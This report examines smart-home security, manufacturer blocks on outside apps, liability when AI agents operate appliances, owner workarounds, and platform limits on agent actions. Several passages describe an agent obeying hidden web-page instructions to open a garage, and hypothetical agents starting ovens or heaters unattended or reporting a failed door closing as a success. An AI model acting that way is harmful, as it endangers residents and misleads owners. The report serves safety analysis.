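Encryption hides the content of messages but not their size and timing. *Things that Matter* (2026) reports that software identified what users were doing from encrypted Matter traffic with over 95% accuracy, and the type of device with at least 88%. A burglar with access to the network might use this to learn when people are usually at home.

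The encryption may also need replacing within the lifetime of current devices. According to *Post-Quantum Session Establishment for Matter over Thread* (2026), Matter's reference software has adopted a first change to protect against quantum computers, but certificates and ordinary connections still use the older methods. Connections using only the new US standard algorithms would need larger messages than Matter now allows.

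#### Devices on old versions

Losty, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 Matter products, mostly bulbs, plugs and bridges, between June 2024 and November 2025 for *Beyond the Hype*. All encrypted their commands, and most kept working without the internet. These results support two of Matter's main promises, but the sample included no locks or ovens.

New Matter versions reached the devices slowly. Half still used Matter 1.0, 11% had reached version 1.4, and only 16% received any update during the study. Bridges received updates more often (three out of six). A new protection in the standard therefore reaches many homes only when the owner buys a new device, and a lock or an oven may stay in use for ten years or more.

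## Why manufacturers restrict outside control

The owner of a Matter lock chooses which controllers to pair with it. Many garage doors and kitchen appliances instead take remote commands only through the manufacturer's cloud, so the manufacturer can refuse any software it has not approved. Manufacturers aimed the best-known refusals at volunteers who connect devices to Home Assistant, but these refusals also stop an AI agent that uses the same connection.

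### Chamberlain, 2023

Chamberlain Group makes garage door openers and runs myQ, the cloud service that lets owners operate them by phone. Home Assistant had supported myQ since February 2017 without Chamberlain's authorisation. In 2023 Chamberlain began blocking the connection, and for months volunteers repeatedly repaired it, only for it to break again, according to Home Assistant's *Removal of MyQ integration* (2023).

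Chamberlain's chief technology officer confirmed the block on 25 October in *A Message About our Decision to Prevent Unauthorized Usage of myQ* (Phillips, 2023), where he wrote that it would make the service faster and more reliable for more than 10 million users. On 7 November the company said that unauthorised apps served only 0.2% of users but caused more than half of all traffic. It said this traffic at times amounted to a "substantial DDOS event", a flood of requests that can overwhelm a service.

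If those figures are right, about 20,000 people each generated roughly 500 times as much traffic as an average user. That is plausible, because software may check the door every few seconds, while a person opens the app a few times a day. But Chamberlain published no traffic records and did not explain why limiting each user's requests would not have been enough.

Home Assistant suspected a commercial motive. It pointed out that Chamberlain's official partners pay to let myQ owners control their own garage doors, and said that an open-source project could not pay the fee. The fee gave Chamberlain a financial reason to block free access, though the traffic problem may still have been real. Home Assistant removed the connection on 6 December 2023.

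Chamberlain later restricted outside control further. A SmartThings forum post, *Chamberlain blocks again With Security+ 3.0! (December 2025)* (2025), reports that the company left the Connectivity Standards Alliance and that its newest openers block the accessories other firms had built to restore access. Some of those accessories connect to the opener by wire and never contact Chamberlain's servers, so server traffic cannot explain blocking them, though security or partner fees could.

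### Haier, 2024

Andre Basche, a software developer, worked out how Haier's hOn app communicates with its appliances and published a free Home Assistant plugin. In January 2024, Haier Europe demanded that he take it down. The company said the plugin was causing "significant economic harm to our Company" and threatened legal action, according to a copy of the project page by Andre0512, Basche's user name. Basche considered removing his work, mostly because of the cost of a legal defence, according to Hackaday's *Haier threatens legal action against Home Assistant plugin developer* (2024).

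Other developers made hundreds of copies within days, and Haier's tone changed. Morbello, Haier Europe's head of brand and connected products, wrote to Basche that the plugin had substantially increased requests to Amazon Web Services, which the company was trying to limit to control costs. He offered a call with Haier's engineers to make the plugin more efficient. *Haier hits Home Assistant plugin dev with takedown notice*, a forum discussion, says the plugin contacted the servers every five seconds. At that rate, one household would send 17,280 requests a day. Checking once a minute would cut that to 1,440.

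Morbello's letter did not formally withdraw the demand, although a participant in that discussion understood that Haier was pulling back. Hackaday's *Haier Europe eases off on legal threat and seeks dialogue* (2024) describes the result as a hope of agreement. It also reports that Haier's US division distanced itself from the demand and that its GE Appliances business had offered a local interface for years. These opposite policies within one group suggest that the European policy was more a business decision than a technical necessity. The change of tone did not guarantee lasting access. In January 2026, some owners reported that they could not log in through the plugin, for reasons that remain unclear.

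### Reasons given and motives alleged

Neither Chamberlain's post nor Haier's demand mentions fire or injury. Haier could have raised safety, because Basche's plugin lists start commands for two oven models and three induction hobs. But an appliance's own conditions for remote operation apply whichever app sends the command, and so does a garage door opener's warning before it closes unattended. Safety would have been a better argument against letting outside software open the garage, since the opener's protections don't keep burglars out.

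In an earlier case, in December 2018, Logitech removed a local interface from its Harmony remote-control hubs after the security firm Tenable found vulnerabilities. Home Assistant's *Logitech Harmony removes local API* (2018) records that the company reversed the decision within days, first offering special software that restored the interface but voided the warranty, and then committing to keep the interface. The vulnerabilities were real, but the reversal suggests that Logitech could address them without permanently removing the interface.

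Critics also allege that manufacturers want owners to use the manufacturers' apps so they can sell subscriptions and collect data. The Haier discussion includes such accusations but little evidence for them. Chamberlain's latest terms, which take effect on 6 January 2027, provide some evidence. They permit the use of content from myQ products for AI training, according to GeekRadar's *myQ’s new terms widen what Chamberlain can do with camera footage* (2026). The company told The Verge that customers can opt out of contributing data. The new terms show that owners' data has commercial value to Chamberlain, but they don't show that the company blocked apps three years earlier because of data.

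Samsung announced that it would end free use of the SmartThings interface for outside software in October 2026 and charge $4.99 a month for a personal plan. That plan covers the Home Assistant connection, according to a newsletter quoted in *A New Enhanced SmartThings API Experience*, a discussion among SmartThings users. One critic, in *Smarthings API Fees*, accepts that servers cost money but argues that enthusiasts bring in customers by recommending products and fixing faults. A fee recovers costs without banning anyone, but a flat monthly price gives a plugin's developer no reason to send fewer requests.

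Other manufacturers leave more of the decision to the owner. *TP-Link/TAPO smart sockets not connecting to Home Assistant* (2026), a February post, describes a setting in TP-Link's app that the owner must switch on before outside software can control the company's smart plugs. Yale updated its app in August to make it easier to connect Matter locks to several platforms (Yale, 2026). Schlage offers an interface that can lock, unlock and manage entry codes, but only to partner platforms it chooses. Both lock makers allow some outside control, so they do not regard all of it as too dangerous.

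### Who is liable when an agent starts an oven

Suppose an agent starts an oven in an empty house, a pizza box inside catches fire, and the smoke injures a neighbour. Product liability law does not make the oven's manufacturer pay simply because its oven was involved. The neighbour normally has to show that the oven was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The outcome depends largely on what went wrong:

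| Cause of the fire | Likely target of a claim | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| A relay sticks on and the cut-out fails | Oven manufacturer | The oven was unsafe even when given an ordinary command |
| The oven heats normally with a box inside | Owner, agent's developer or oven manufacturer | Somebody should have prevented an unattended start |
| The agent follows a hidden instruction | Agent's developer, perhaps also the platform | The software lacked protection against a known attack |
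| Somebody had bypassed the cut-out | Whoever bypassed it | The oven no longer had its original protection |

The second row is the hardest case because every part worked as designed. The neighbour would have to argue that the design itself was unsafe, which in many US states means showing that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Candidates include Home Connect's expiring remote-start permission and the door-opening condition in the earlier version of UL 858. The manufacturer could reply that its oven met the current standard, which in most states is useful evidence but not conclusive.

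Manufacturers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse, meaning mistakes people can be expected to make. Leaving a box in an oven is clearly foreseeable, since UL 858 requires a warning about it. Whether a manufacturer should have expected an AI agent to start the oven depends more on the date, because this becomes easier to foresee as more platforms allow agents.

Modification after sale can protect the manufacturer from liability. If somebody bypasses an oven's thermal cut-out and the oven then overheats, the manufacturer can argue that the dangerous condition did not exist when it sold the oven. An agent or plugin that only sends ordinary commands such as "start" does not modify the oven, but a plugin that replaced the oven's safety software would.

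Warnings help a manufacturer only if people can reasonably follow them. Chamberlain's *Smart Garage Control Quick Start Guide* tells owners, "Always keep moving door in sight", and warns that the door can operate unattended and could move unexpectedly. Someone who closes the garage from the office cannot follow the first instruction. US courts generally do not accept a warning as a substitute for a safer design if one was reasonably available.

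#### The new European directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier ones, so two identical ovens could fall under different rules if the manufacturer supplied one in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

The new directive counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. An injured person could therefore claim against the developer of a defective agent as well as the manufacturer of a defective oven. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect a volunteer who publishes a plugin.

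In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety, and the effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. An oven manufacturer must therefore consider the possibility of commands from an agent when it assesses its oven. If a defect in the oven and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the third party. The injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation owed.

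It is hard to prove that software is defective without inspecting it, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In a case about an oven fire, the outcome could depend on records of which software sent the command and what the oven did next.

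The directive gives manufacturers only limited reason to block outside apps. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective component or connected service if it authorised or consented to the connection. But the directive's recitals, which explain how to read it, state that making a connection technically possible, or not prohibiting it, does not amount to consent. Haier would not become responsible for defects in Basche's plugin merely by tolerating it. A manufacturer would take on more risk if it partnered with another company and presented that company's agent as part of its own product.

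#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The directive covers compensation for people after an injury, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected products before they go on sale. The act entered into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. They include protection against unauthorised access, secure default settings and security updates, normally for at least five years. Smart locks and home alarms face stricter assessment than ovens.

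The act requires manufacturers to limit the interfaces that attackers could use, which gives them a reason to close undocumented ones. It does not require them to block software the owner chooses. A manufacturer could instead publish an interface that checks who is connecting and limits what each app can do.

#### The United States

US product liability is mostly state law, so it can vary by state. Courts also disagree about whether software alone is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, but only to the extent that they concerned the design of its app. That was an early ruling in one case, whereas the European directive defines software as a product for every member state.

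The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set compulsory rules, as it did for garage doors, and seek recalls, but it does not compensate injured people. Companies must tell it promptly when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If agents repeatedly started one model of oven by accident, the Commission could ask the manufacturer to change it even if no court had found anyone liable. The Commission's powers over the agent are less clear, because the law was written for physical consumer goods. Complying with a Commission rule does not automatically protect a manufacturer from a lawsuit.

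#### No decided case on agents and appliances

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have published a decision about an AI agent operating a household appliance. The closest rulings concern chatbots. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An oven manufacturer or agent developer would probably fail with the same argument, but the ruling does not help to divide responsibility between the two.

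### What manufacturers' terms disclaim

Manufacturers also try to limit their liability by contract. Chamberlain Group's *License and Terms of Use* (2023) describes myQ as "NOT an 'alarm' or security system". The terms cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the previous year's fees, even for injury or death, and allow it to stop working with any outside service "in its absolute discretion".

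Under Chamberlain's myQ terms, any communication from outside software that the owner uses "shall be deemed a communication authorized by you". If an agent follows a hidden instruction on a web page and opens the garage, the command counts as authorised by the owner. The terms also require the owner to cover Chamberlain's costs if someone else sues the company over the owner's use of myQ.

Courts may not enforce all of these terms, which include a notice that some states restrict limits on liability. Under the commercial code that nearly every US state has adopted, a limit on compensation for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unfair. That rule may not apply to myQ, which Chamberlain's terms describe as a licence and not a sale of goods. An injured neighbour has usually not agreed to the terms. In the EU, manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude or limit what they owe an injured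 person under the new directive. Chamberlain publishes separate terms for European residents.

In *The Company That Makes My Garage Door Opener*, Heer (2026) compares the alarm disclaimer with the version that takes effect in January 2027. In the new version, the company tells owners not to rely on myQ products in place of proper safety detectors, even if the products include alarm functions. Heer's opener came with his house, and he writes that if he rejects the new terms, he has about a month to replace it at his own expense.

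### Whether the EU Data Act gives a right to control

The EU Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives people who own or rent a connected product the right to free access to the data it generates, in real time where relevant and feasible. They can also have the manufacturer send the data to another company. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed so that users can get the data easily and, where feasible, directly.

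These rights cover data but not control. The act requires a manufacturer to let an owner see that the oven is at 180 °C, but not to accept a "stop" command from the owner's agent, let alone a "start" command. This distinction has some safety value, because reading a temperature cannot start a fire. But it also means that an agent could detect that an oven had been left on and have no way to turn it off.

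An owner's right to share a device's data does not extend to the largest platform companies, including Google, Amazon and Apple, so the owner could not use it to supply data to an agent run by one of them. The manufacturer and the user can also agree to restrict access to data if that access would undermine the product's legal security requirements and seriously endanger people. This could matter for a lock, because its history shows when a house is usually empty.

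Basche's plugin reads seven values from a Haier oven, including the temperature, the program and the time remaining. It can also start and stop the oven and change its target temperature. The Data Act did not yet apply when Haier sent its demand in January 2024. It would now support an owner's request for data like those seven values, but Haier could still refuse every command.

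## How owners go round manufacturers' limits

Owners who want more control than a manufacturer allows usually connect the device to open-source software such as Home Assistant, replace its built-in software, wire an extra controller to it, or operate it from outside with a smart plug or a small motor that presses its buttons. An agent with access to the owner's platform can then send commands the same way.

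| Route | What the owner usually loses | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Local control through Home Assistant | Checks in the manufacturer's app and cloud | Everything in the device, including any remote-start permission |
| Replacement firmware | The manufacturer's software limits and updates, and the value of its certification | Mechanical parts such as a thermal fuse |
| Added controller | Cloud checks, and sometimes the warning that goes with remote commands | The device's own sensors and safety mechanisms |
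| Smart plug or button presser | Any rule that somebody must be at the appliance | Cut-outs and door switches, though a plug can reset some cut-outs |

### Local control and replacement firmware

Many of Home Assistant's connections have the manufacturer's approval. Volunteers built others by working out undocumented interfaces, as they did for myQ and Haier's hOn. Those two still ran through the manufacturer's cloud, but a connection inside the home bypasses it. If a lock maker's cloud requires a PIN before unlocking but the lock itself does not, a local command unlocks the door without one.

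The device's own rules, such as an oven's remote-start permission, apply to local commands as well.

Some owners replace a device's firmware, the software stored in it, with open-source alternatives such as ESPHome and Tasmota, mostly on plugs, switches, lights and sensors. This carries little risk on a lamp, but some smart plugs use software to switch off when the current is too high, and that protection is lost unless somebody sets it up again after the replacement. New firmware could also remove an appliance's thermal cut-out if the cut-out is software, whereas a mechanical thermal fuse would still work.

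A laboratory's certification covers the software it tested. Replacement software that an owner installs may be just as good, but nobody has put it through the same fault tests. The owner also depends on volunteers for security fixes, although volunteers sometimes support a product for longer than its maker does.

### A controller wired to the garage door

The best-known added controller is ratgdo, a small circuit board for garage door openers. Its creator, Paul Wieland, was frustrated by Chamberlain's block on outside apps. According to Konnected, which makes a competing controller, he worked out the messages that digital wall buttons send to the opener by wire, and his board imitates them. Home Assistant recommended ratgdo when it dropped myQ in 2023. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ratcloud, which sells the board, ratgdo needs no cloud service and myQ continues to work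 alongside it. It does not work with Chamberlain's newest openers, which use Security+ 3.0.

The photoelectric beam across the doorway still protects people when an owner connects a board to the control wires, because the opener itself responds to the beam, as Chamberlain Group explains on its support pages. The separate mechanism that reverses the door on contact is inside the opener's housing, according to the 2018 text of the federal rule on govinfo, so the board does not affect it either.

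Ratgdo might be able to get round a garage door's beam sensors, because it imitates a wall control. According to a LiftMaster manual, if the sensors are missing or misaligned, a remote control cannot close the door, but somebody can still close it by holding down the wall button. The commands in ratgdo's *Features* include "open" and "close" but none that imitates a held button. In *Garage door stuck in "opening"*, a ratgdo owner reports that the door would not close after something knocked a sensor out of place. This single report is consistent with the manual.

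ratgdo also reads the beam's status and passes it to the home platform. With some other makes of opener it cannot, because the sensors use a different voltage, but it can still move the door. The opener's own response to the beam does not depend on this reading. An agent would simply have no explanation for a door that refused to close.

The warning before an unattended closing is much less certain. ratgdo sends the opener the same message a wall button would, so the opener cannot detect that the garage is empty. ratgdo therefore has to provide the warning, and whether it does depends on the board, its firmware and the owner's settings.

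Only one of the three boards in ratcloud's *Features*, the ratgdo32 disco, has a beeper. The owner can set a delay of zero to 60 seconds before the door closes, and according to ratcloud's set-up notes, the beeper sounds only if the delay is above zero. The firmware for Apple Home has stricter defaults. ratgdo (2024) added beeps during the delay, and ratgdo (2025) made five seconds the default, with a warning for anyone who chooses less. On an older board, one ratgdo release flashed the lights without beeping, although the federal rule requires both light and sound.

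Some software deliberately closes garage doors without the warning. The plugin *homebridge-ratgdo* by hjdhjd, which connects ratgdo to Apple Home, advertises closing the door without "the requisite safety warning and delay". Customers of the security company Alert 360, who close their doors through an authorised service, can neither turn off the beeping nor turn it down, according to the company's *Can I Mute The Beeping Sound Made By The Garage Door Operator*.

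An added controller can still give a warning before it closes the door. Konnected criticised ratgdo for lacking this warning and added one to its own version of the software. According to Konnected's *GDO blaQ API Introduction*, its controller beeps and flashes before closing an open door, wherever the command came from. The installation guide, Konnected (2025), tells owners not to disable the warning and to use the controller only with openers made after 1993 that have a working beam. ratgdo can operate any opener with a simple two-wire control, which could include older ones with no beam.

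The federal rule, as reproduced by LegalFix, similarly distinguishes entrapment protection from the warning. Under the rule, an accessory that sends only a momentary signal leaves the opener's entrapment protection intact, but the accessory or the opener must still give the warning.

On many openers from other manufacturers, ratgdo can only toggle the door unless it has an extra position sensor. The rule then requires a warning before any movement, since the controller cannot determine which way the door will go. Toggling also creates a burglary risk, because an agent that tries to close an already closed door would open it and, without the sensor, would get no report of the mistake.

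A "close" command can also fail. ratgdo (2026) lists a known fault in which some older Chamberlain openers do not close the door after the delay, and recommends watching the door to make sure it shuts. An agent that reported success as soon as it sent the command could leave the garage open all night.

### Smart plugs and button pressers

A smart plug can switch an appliance on and off without access to its electronics. Suppose somebody sets a simple heater to "high" on Sunday and turns it off at the plug. On Tuesday a child hangs a wet towel over it. On Wednesday an agent finds the room cold and switches on the plug, and the heater starts under the towel. The rules for remote operation assume that somebody has turned the heater on by hand, but in this case somebody did so three days earlier, when nothing was covering it.

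Many heaters with electronic controls stay off after their power returns until somebody presses a button. A motorised button presser can do that too, and it could also press an oven's start button or renew a remote-start permission every morning. The appliance treats a press as proof that a person is there, which was a reasonable assumption when these rules were written.

Manufacturers also sell versions of this idea for garages. THIRDREALITY offers a controller that holds the owner's existing remote control and connects it to platforms through Matter, with no wiring. The opener responds to a command sent this way as it would to an ordinary press of the remote, so the beam and the reversing mechanism still work. Any warning about an unattended closing, however, has to come from the added device.

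A motorised button presser does not alter the inside of the appliance, so a microwave still will not start with its door open. A smart plug can interfere more, because some cut-outs reset when they lose power. For this reason, one heater manual on ManualsLib forbids any external switching device, such as a timer. Another maker's manual on the same site contains nearly the same caution.

The plug can also overheat. A 1,500-watt heater on a 120-volt supply draws 12.5 amps, too much for a plug rated at 10 amps. If the plug's relay then sticks on, the agent can no longer turn off the heater, and only the heater's own thermostat and cut-out limit the heat.

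### Fire advice and what the figures cover

Official advice in Britain is against running heaters unattended. Hertfordshire County Council tells residents to switch off portable heaters whenever they leave the room and to keep them at least a metre from anything that can burn. Warwickshire County Council's *Portable heaters* also recommends plugging them directly into a wall socket and choosing models with tip-over and overheating protection. Those protections still work when the heater is plugged into a smart plug. Some newer heaters also have sensors that turn them off when an object comes too close, according to a pamphlet from the Louisiana Housing Corporation. This would help with a nearby curtain, which an ordinary tip-over switch doesn't detect.

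In Wales247, Bleddyn Jones of South Wales Fire and Rescue Service urged households on off-peak electricity schemes never to leave appliances running unattended, especially overnight. A sleeping family has less time to escape a fire. But cheaper electricity at night gives people, and agents that manage their energy bills, a reason to run appliances then.

Ards and North Down Borough Council in Northern Ireland appears to disagree, recommending a timer or thermostat because it prevents overheating and saves energy. Much of the conflict disappears if switching a heater off is considered separately from switching it on. A timer that switches a heater off after an hour reduces the danger of leaving it on by mistake, while one that switches it on in an empty room creates the situation the other councils warn about.

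The available fire figures are too broad to measure the risk from plugs and timers. Jones said that Welsh fire services had attended almost a thousand accidental electrical fires in homes over three years. Hereford & Worcester Fire and Rescue Service attributes about 4,000 home fires a year to dangerous electrics. Both totals include faulty wiring and many kinds of appliance, and neither counts heaters on smart plugs separately. The case against using heaters this way is therefore based on how such fires start and on the manufacturers' instructions.

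### How many owners do this

The most detailed numbers come from Home Assistant, which counts installations whose owners agree to report. Its statistics page showed 661,006 active installations in August 2026. Home Assistant estimates that less than a quarter of users take part, which implies more than 2.6 million installations in all. *The first of many*, the annual report for 2025 from the Open Home Foundation, which owns the project, gives a consistent figure of over two million. Each installation has its own identifier, which Home Assistant removes after 60 days without an update, so abandoned systems do not inflate the count for long.

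Home Assistant (2021) announced its first 100,000 reporting installations in November 2021. That number has since grown more than sixfold, although some of the growth could come from a larger share of owners agreeing to report.

None of these totals counts bypasses. A household that uses Home Assistant only to control lamps in ways the manufacturer approves counts the same as one that uses it to bypass an oven manufacturer's cloud service. Figures for particular connections don't isolate bypasses either. In 2021, 17.7% of reporting installations used ESPHome, but people also use ESPHome to build their own sensors, and Konnected sells its garage controller with ESPHome preinstalled. Tasmota devices often connect through MQTT, a general messaging system, so they can be counted only under MQTT.

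In February 2026, Home Assistant's *2026.2* (2026) invited owners to contribute anonymous details of their devices to a shared database, which may provide better data. Even a full list of models would not show which heaters are connected to smart plugs, because the software detects only the plug. For a single manufacturer, the closest figure is still Chamberlain's claim that 0.2% of myQ users used unauthorised apps before the block.

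### The case for going round a limit

Most Home Assistant owners who answer surveys want independence from the manufacturer's servers. *Anonymous and open to all* (Schulz and Bostan, 2026) reports on 8,616 survey responses collected from December 2024 to February 2025. Among those who had chosen Home Assistant, 89.3% gave local control as a reason. The survey was in English only and took more than 40 minutes on average, and 78.3% of primary users worked or studied in technology or engineering. The respondents were therefore unusually committed, and the result is a good guide only to enthusiasts' motives.

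Owners have a sound reason to want local control. Those whose heated beds stuck during the cloud outage of October 2025 would have been safer with a local "off" command. Local software can also keep a product useful after its maker closes the service, when the owner would otherwise lose some controls or have to throw the device away.

Owners can also set stricter rules than the manufacturer did. The same plugin that offers to close a garage without a warning has a read-only mode, in which Apple Home can show whether the door is open but cannot move it. An agent limited to this mode could still remind the owner at bedtime that the door is open, without the risk of letting in a burglar. ratgdo can disable the opener's wireless remotes, for example while the family is on holiday, and can delay closing for up to 60 seconds, compared with the five that the federal rule requires. An owner could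 also let an agent turn a heater's plug off but never on, a setting few manufacturers offer.

These rules are only as dependable as the person who maintains them, and the rest of the household may not know what they are. Schulz and Bostan found that one person typically sets up and maintains the system while partners and children just use the devices. In the heater example, the child with the wet towel had no reason to expect the heater could come on by itself. A manufacturer's rule that somebody must press a button at the heater protects the child without anyone explaining it. An owner who removes that rule needs another safeguard that protects everyone in the house, such as keeping the heater off until a person in the room turns it on.

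## Which device actions platforms allow AI agents, 2024 to 2026

The platform has to determine what an agent may do with a device, however the owner connects it. Google bars certain actions for every user, while Home Assistant lets each owner choose which devices a language model can access.

### From Gemini's first exclusions to Home MCP

Google began letting Gemini, its AI assistant, control home devices in late 2024. Google says the feature at first worked only on Android and in English. *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* (Willison, 2024) quotes the original limits. Gemini could control lights, heating and cooling, window coverings, televisions, washing machines, coffee makers and vacuums. It could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and instead gave the user a link to the Google Home app. Willison took this restriction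 as a sign that Google had thought at least a little about prompt injection.

These exclusions mainly protect against intruders, as Google's compulsory PINs do, and they do not cover heaters. Google now lists turning on a heater and raising its temperature as things users can ask Gemini to do, though Gemini still can't unlock a door or complete a security action that needs a PIN. Connecting Gemini to Google Home also gives it access to devices added later, such as a new heater, without a further decision by the user. Google warns users not to rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop something could hurt somebody, but leaves them to judge which devices that covers.

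9to5Google reported that an update let Gemini control "non-sensitive devices", such as lights, from a locked phone. For locks and cameras, Gemini opens the Google Home app. Someone who picks up the owner's locked phone may therefore be able to switch on a lamp, but can't use Gemini to unlock the door.

Some owners want AI agents to control more than platforms allow. In ElPell's *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a forum thread from August 2025, an owner asks why Gemini on a watch won't open the garage. A Google community specialist replies that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security. Yet according to CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update*, parents can give a child under 13 access to Google Home, and the child can then unlock the front door after school. The two rules are compatible if permission depends on who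 sends the command as well as what it does. A child at the door can see who else is there, and instructions hidden on a web page can't hijack the child.

#### Home Assistant's exposure rule

Home Assistant's ordinary tools give language models access only to devices that the owner has exposed to Assist, the platform's voice assistant. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) presents the owner's choice of devices as a way to keep AI out of anything critical. By default, conventional software also handles the commands it understands and passes only the rest to the model. For example, it handles "Turn on the kitchen light" itself but passes on "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" The model therefore has fewer commands to get wrong, although the vague ones it receives are the easiest to misread.

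In Home Assistant, an owner chooses which entities to expose to an agent. An entity is a single sensor or controllable function, so an owner can often expose an oven's temperature reading without exposing its power switch. A lock is usually one entity, so the owner can't use exposure to allow locking without also allowing unlocking. SmartThings' lock capability has the same limit.

By default, Home Assistant's newer connection for outside agents gives them every set of tools, including sets that other software adds later. The exposure rule therefore holds only if the owner restricts the connection to the "Device control" set.

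The read-only setting applies only to the connection's main web address. Each set of tools also has its own address, where the setting does not apply. If an owner turns on read-only mode but gives the agent the separate "Device control" address, the agent can still control every exposed device.

#### Google's opening to outside agents

Google opened Home MCP to early users on 16 September 2026. An outside agent can use it to control devices and read their event history. In the announcement, Google describes rate limits and a ban on "sensitive actions like unlocking doors", and warns that some agents may behave in undesired ways. Unlocking is the only example Google gives, so it is unclear from the announcement whether an outside agent can turn on a heater or start an oven. A cautious owner should assume that it can.

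Few homes are likely to use Home MCP yet. Constantin reports that early access is open only to US subscribers on a $20-a-month plan, and that they must first create a Google Cloud project and configure sign-in themselves.

#### Amazon, Apple and Samsung

The limits that Amazon, Apple and Samsung set for outside agents are less clear, but their rules for voice assistants and apps give some indication. Before a voice assistant can unlock a door, Amazon requires a spoken PIN and Apple requires an unlocked phone. Google's Home MCP bans unlocking. On Samsung's SmartThings, an agent with the lock permission could also unlock the door, unless the platform or the lock added another check.

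Owners can also connect one device to several platforms, in which case the most permissive platform an agent can access determines what the agent can do. For example, if a Matter lock is connected to both Google Home and Home Assistant, an agent with access to both could unlock it through Home Assistant despite Google's ban.

### Google's list of blocked actions

Google's *Blocked actions in automations on Android* is much more detailed than the Home MCP announcement, listing 54 blocked actions on 28 types of device. The list applies to automations that apps create through Google's programming interface, which rejects any automation containing a blocked action. It does not apply to direct requests to Gemini, and Google has not presented it as the list for Home MCP.

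Google's list gives no reasons, so the last column below is inference:

| Devices | Blocked actions | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ovens, cooktops, grills, heaters, kettles, boilers, fireplaces, electric blankets | Turning on | Fire or burns with nobody watching |
| Thermostats, air conditioners | Turning off | Dangerous cold or heat indoors |
| Doors, garage doors, gates, windows | Unlocking, opening and closing | Burglary; trapping somebody |
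| Valves | Opening and closing | Flooding; loss of water |
| Baths, showers, taps | Filling or dispensing, setting the temperature, pausing and resuming | Scalding or flooding |
| Alarms | Arming and disarming | Loss of protection |
| Lawnmowers | Turning on | Injury from the blades |

Google's rules for developers support parts of this reading. Google requires a second check before any operation that could leave a device in a "non-secure or disabled state" and asks for safety certificates for appliances that get dangerously hot. It bars apps from endangering people by adjusting thermostats or smoke detectors automatically. It also bars controlling a pool cover from inside the home, presumably because the user may not see someone in the water. The same concern would explain the block on closing garage doors and gates.

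Gemini can do several things that the list forbids, such as turning on a heater or turning off an air conditioner, most likely because a person has just asked Gemini and may notice the result, whereas an automation may run weeks later in an empty house. Commands from an agent using Home MCP may look like direct requests, but Google's announcement also describes agents working on "proactive" tasks, which nobody has just requested. The stricter list would be the better model for those tasks.

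#### Oddities in the list

The list prevents an automation from turning off a thermostat but not a boiler or a heater, although turning off any of the three can leave a house cold. It also does not block changes to a thermostat's temperature, so an automation could choose the lowest setting, with nearly the same effect as turning the thermostat off.

It blocks temperature changes for showers and taps, but not for ovens. An automation might be able to raise the temperature of an oven that someone has already turned on, unless another rule prevents this.

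Electrical outlets don't appear, so an automation that can't turn on a heater directly could turn on a smart plug that powers one. Google's developer rules require accurate device types and give the example of a space heater wrongly registered as a dimmable light. A smart plug registered as an outlet complies with that rule, whatever the owner plugs into it.

Some blocks stop the safer action as well as the dangerous one. For example, an automation can't close a water valve when a sensor detects a leak. In homes without fire sprinklers, this block mainly prevents a useful response to a burst pipe.

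The block on alarms has a simpler explanation. Google's interface uses one command, "ArmDisarm", for both arming and disarming, so blocking it to prevent disarming also prevents arming. Google's own app allows more. Droid Life reported in early 2026 that the app's automations could arm a security system and turn on a coffee machine, and Android Authority also listed arming among new features in May. Google may trust automations that people build in its own app more than those that outside software creates.

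Features can also be missing for reasons unrelated to safety. In March 2026, Google added actions such as playing music and telling a joke to its manual automation editor, but not yet to its AI tools for creating automations. Telling a joke poses little risk, so the omission looks like unfinished development.

### Six criteria for choosing a tier

Google's exclusions and the oddities in its list suggest six criteria for assigning an action to a tier:

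- **Severity** is the worst outcome that could realistically follow.
- **Reversibility** is whether a later command can undo the harm. Relocking a door restores the lock, but doesn't remove a burglar.
- **Time to harm** determines whether anyone could notice a mistake and correct it.
- **Presence** covers who is near the device, both to notice a hazard and to be hurt by it.
- **Physical access** is whether the people affected can override the command by hand, for example with a thumb turn or a wall thermostat.
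- **The cost of inaction** is what happens if the platform refuses or waits for an answer.

The table applies the tiers to ten actions. The tiers are a judgement based on the hazards described so far, not any platform's policy.

| Action | Main danger | Can a later command undo the harm? | Time to harm | Usual tier | What changes the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | Disturbed sleep | Mostly | Immediate, but minor | Unattended | Confirm if somebody is asleep in the room |
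| Turn off an oven | Spoiled meal | Partly | Minutes | Unattended | Confirm if somebody is cooking |
| Lock the front door | Somebody shut outside | Usually | Minutes to hours in the cold | Unattended | Confirm if a resident is outside without a key |
| Turn off the heating | Frozen pipes, illness | No | Hours | Confirm | Unattended in mild weather; barred in a hard frost |
| Close the garage door | Somebody trapped | No | Seconds | Confirm | Unattended if the opener gives a warning and has working entrapment protection |
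| Close the main water valve | No water, perhaps even for sprinklers | Partly | Seconds in a fire | Confirm | Unattended during a leak; barred if sprinklers need the water |
| Start an oven | Fire | No | Minutes | Confirm, after a look inside | Barred in an empty house |
| Turn on a portable heater | Fire | No | Minutes | Confirm, from inside the room | Barred in an empty room |
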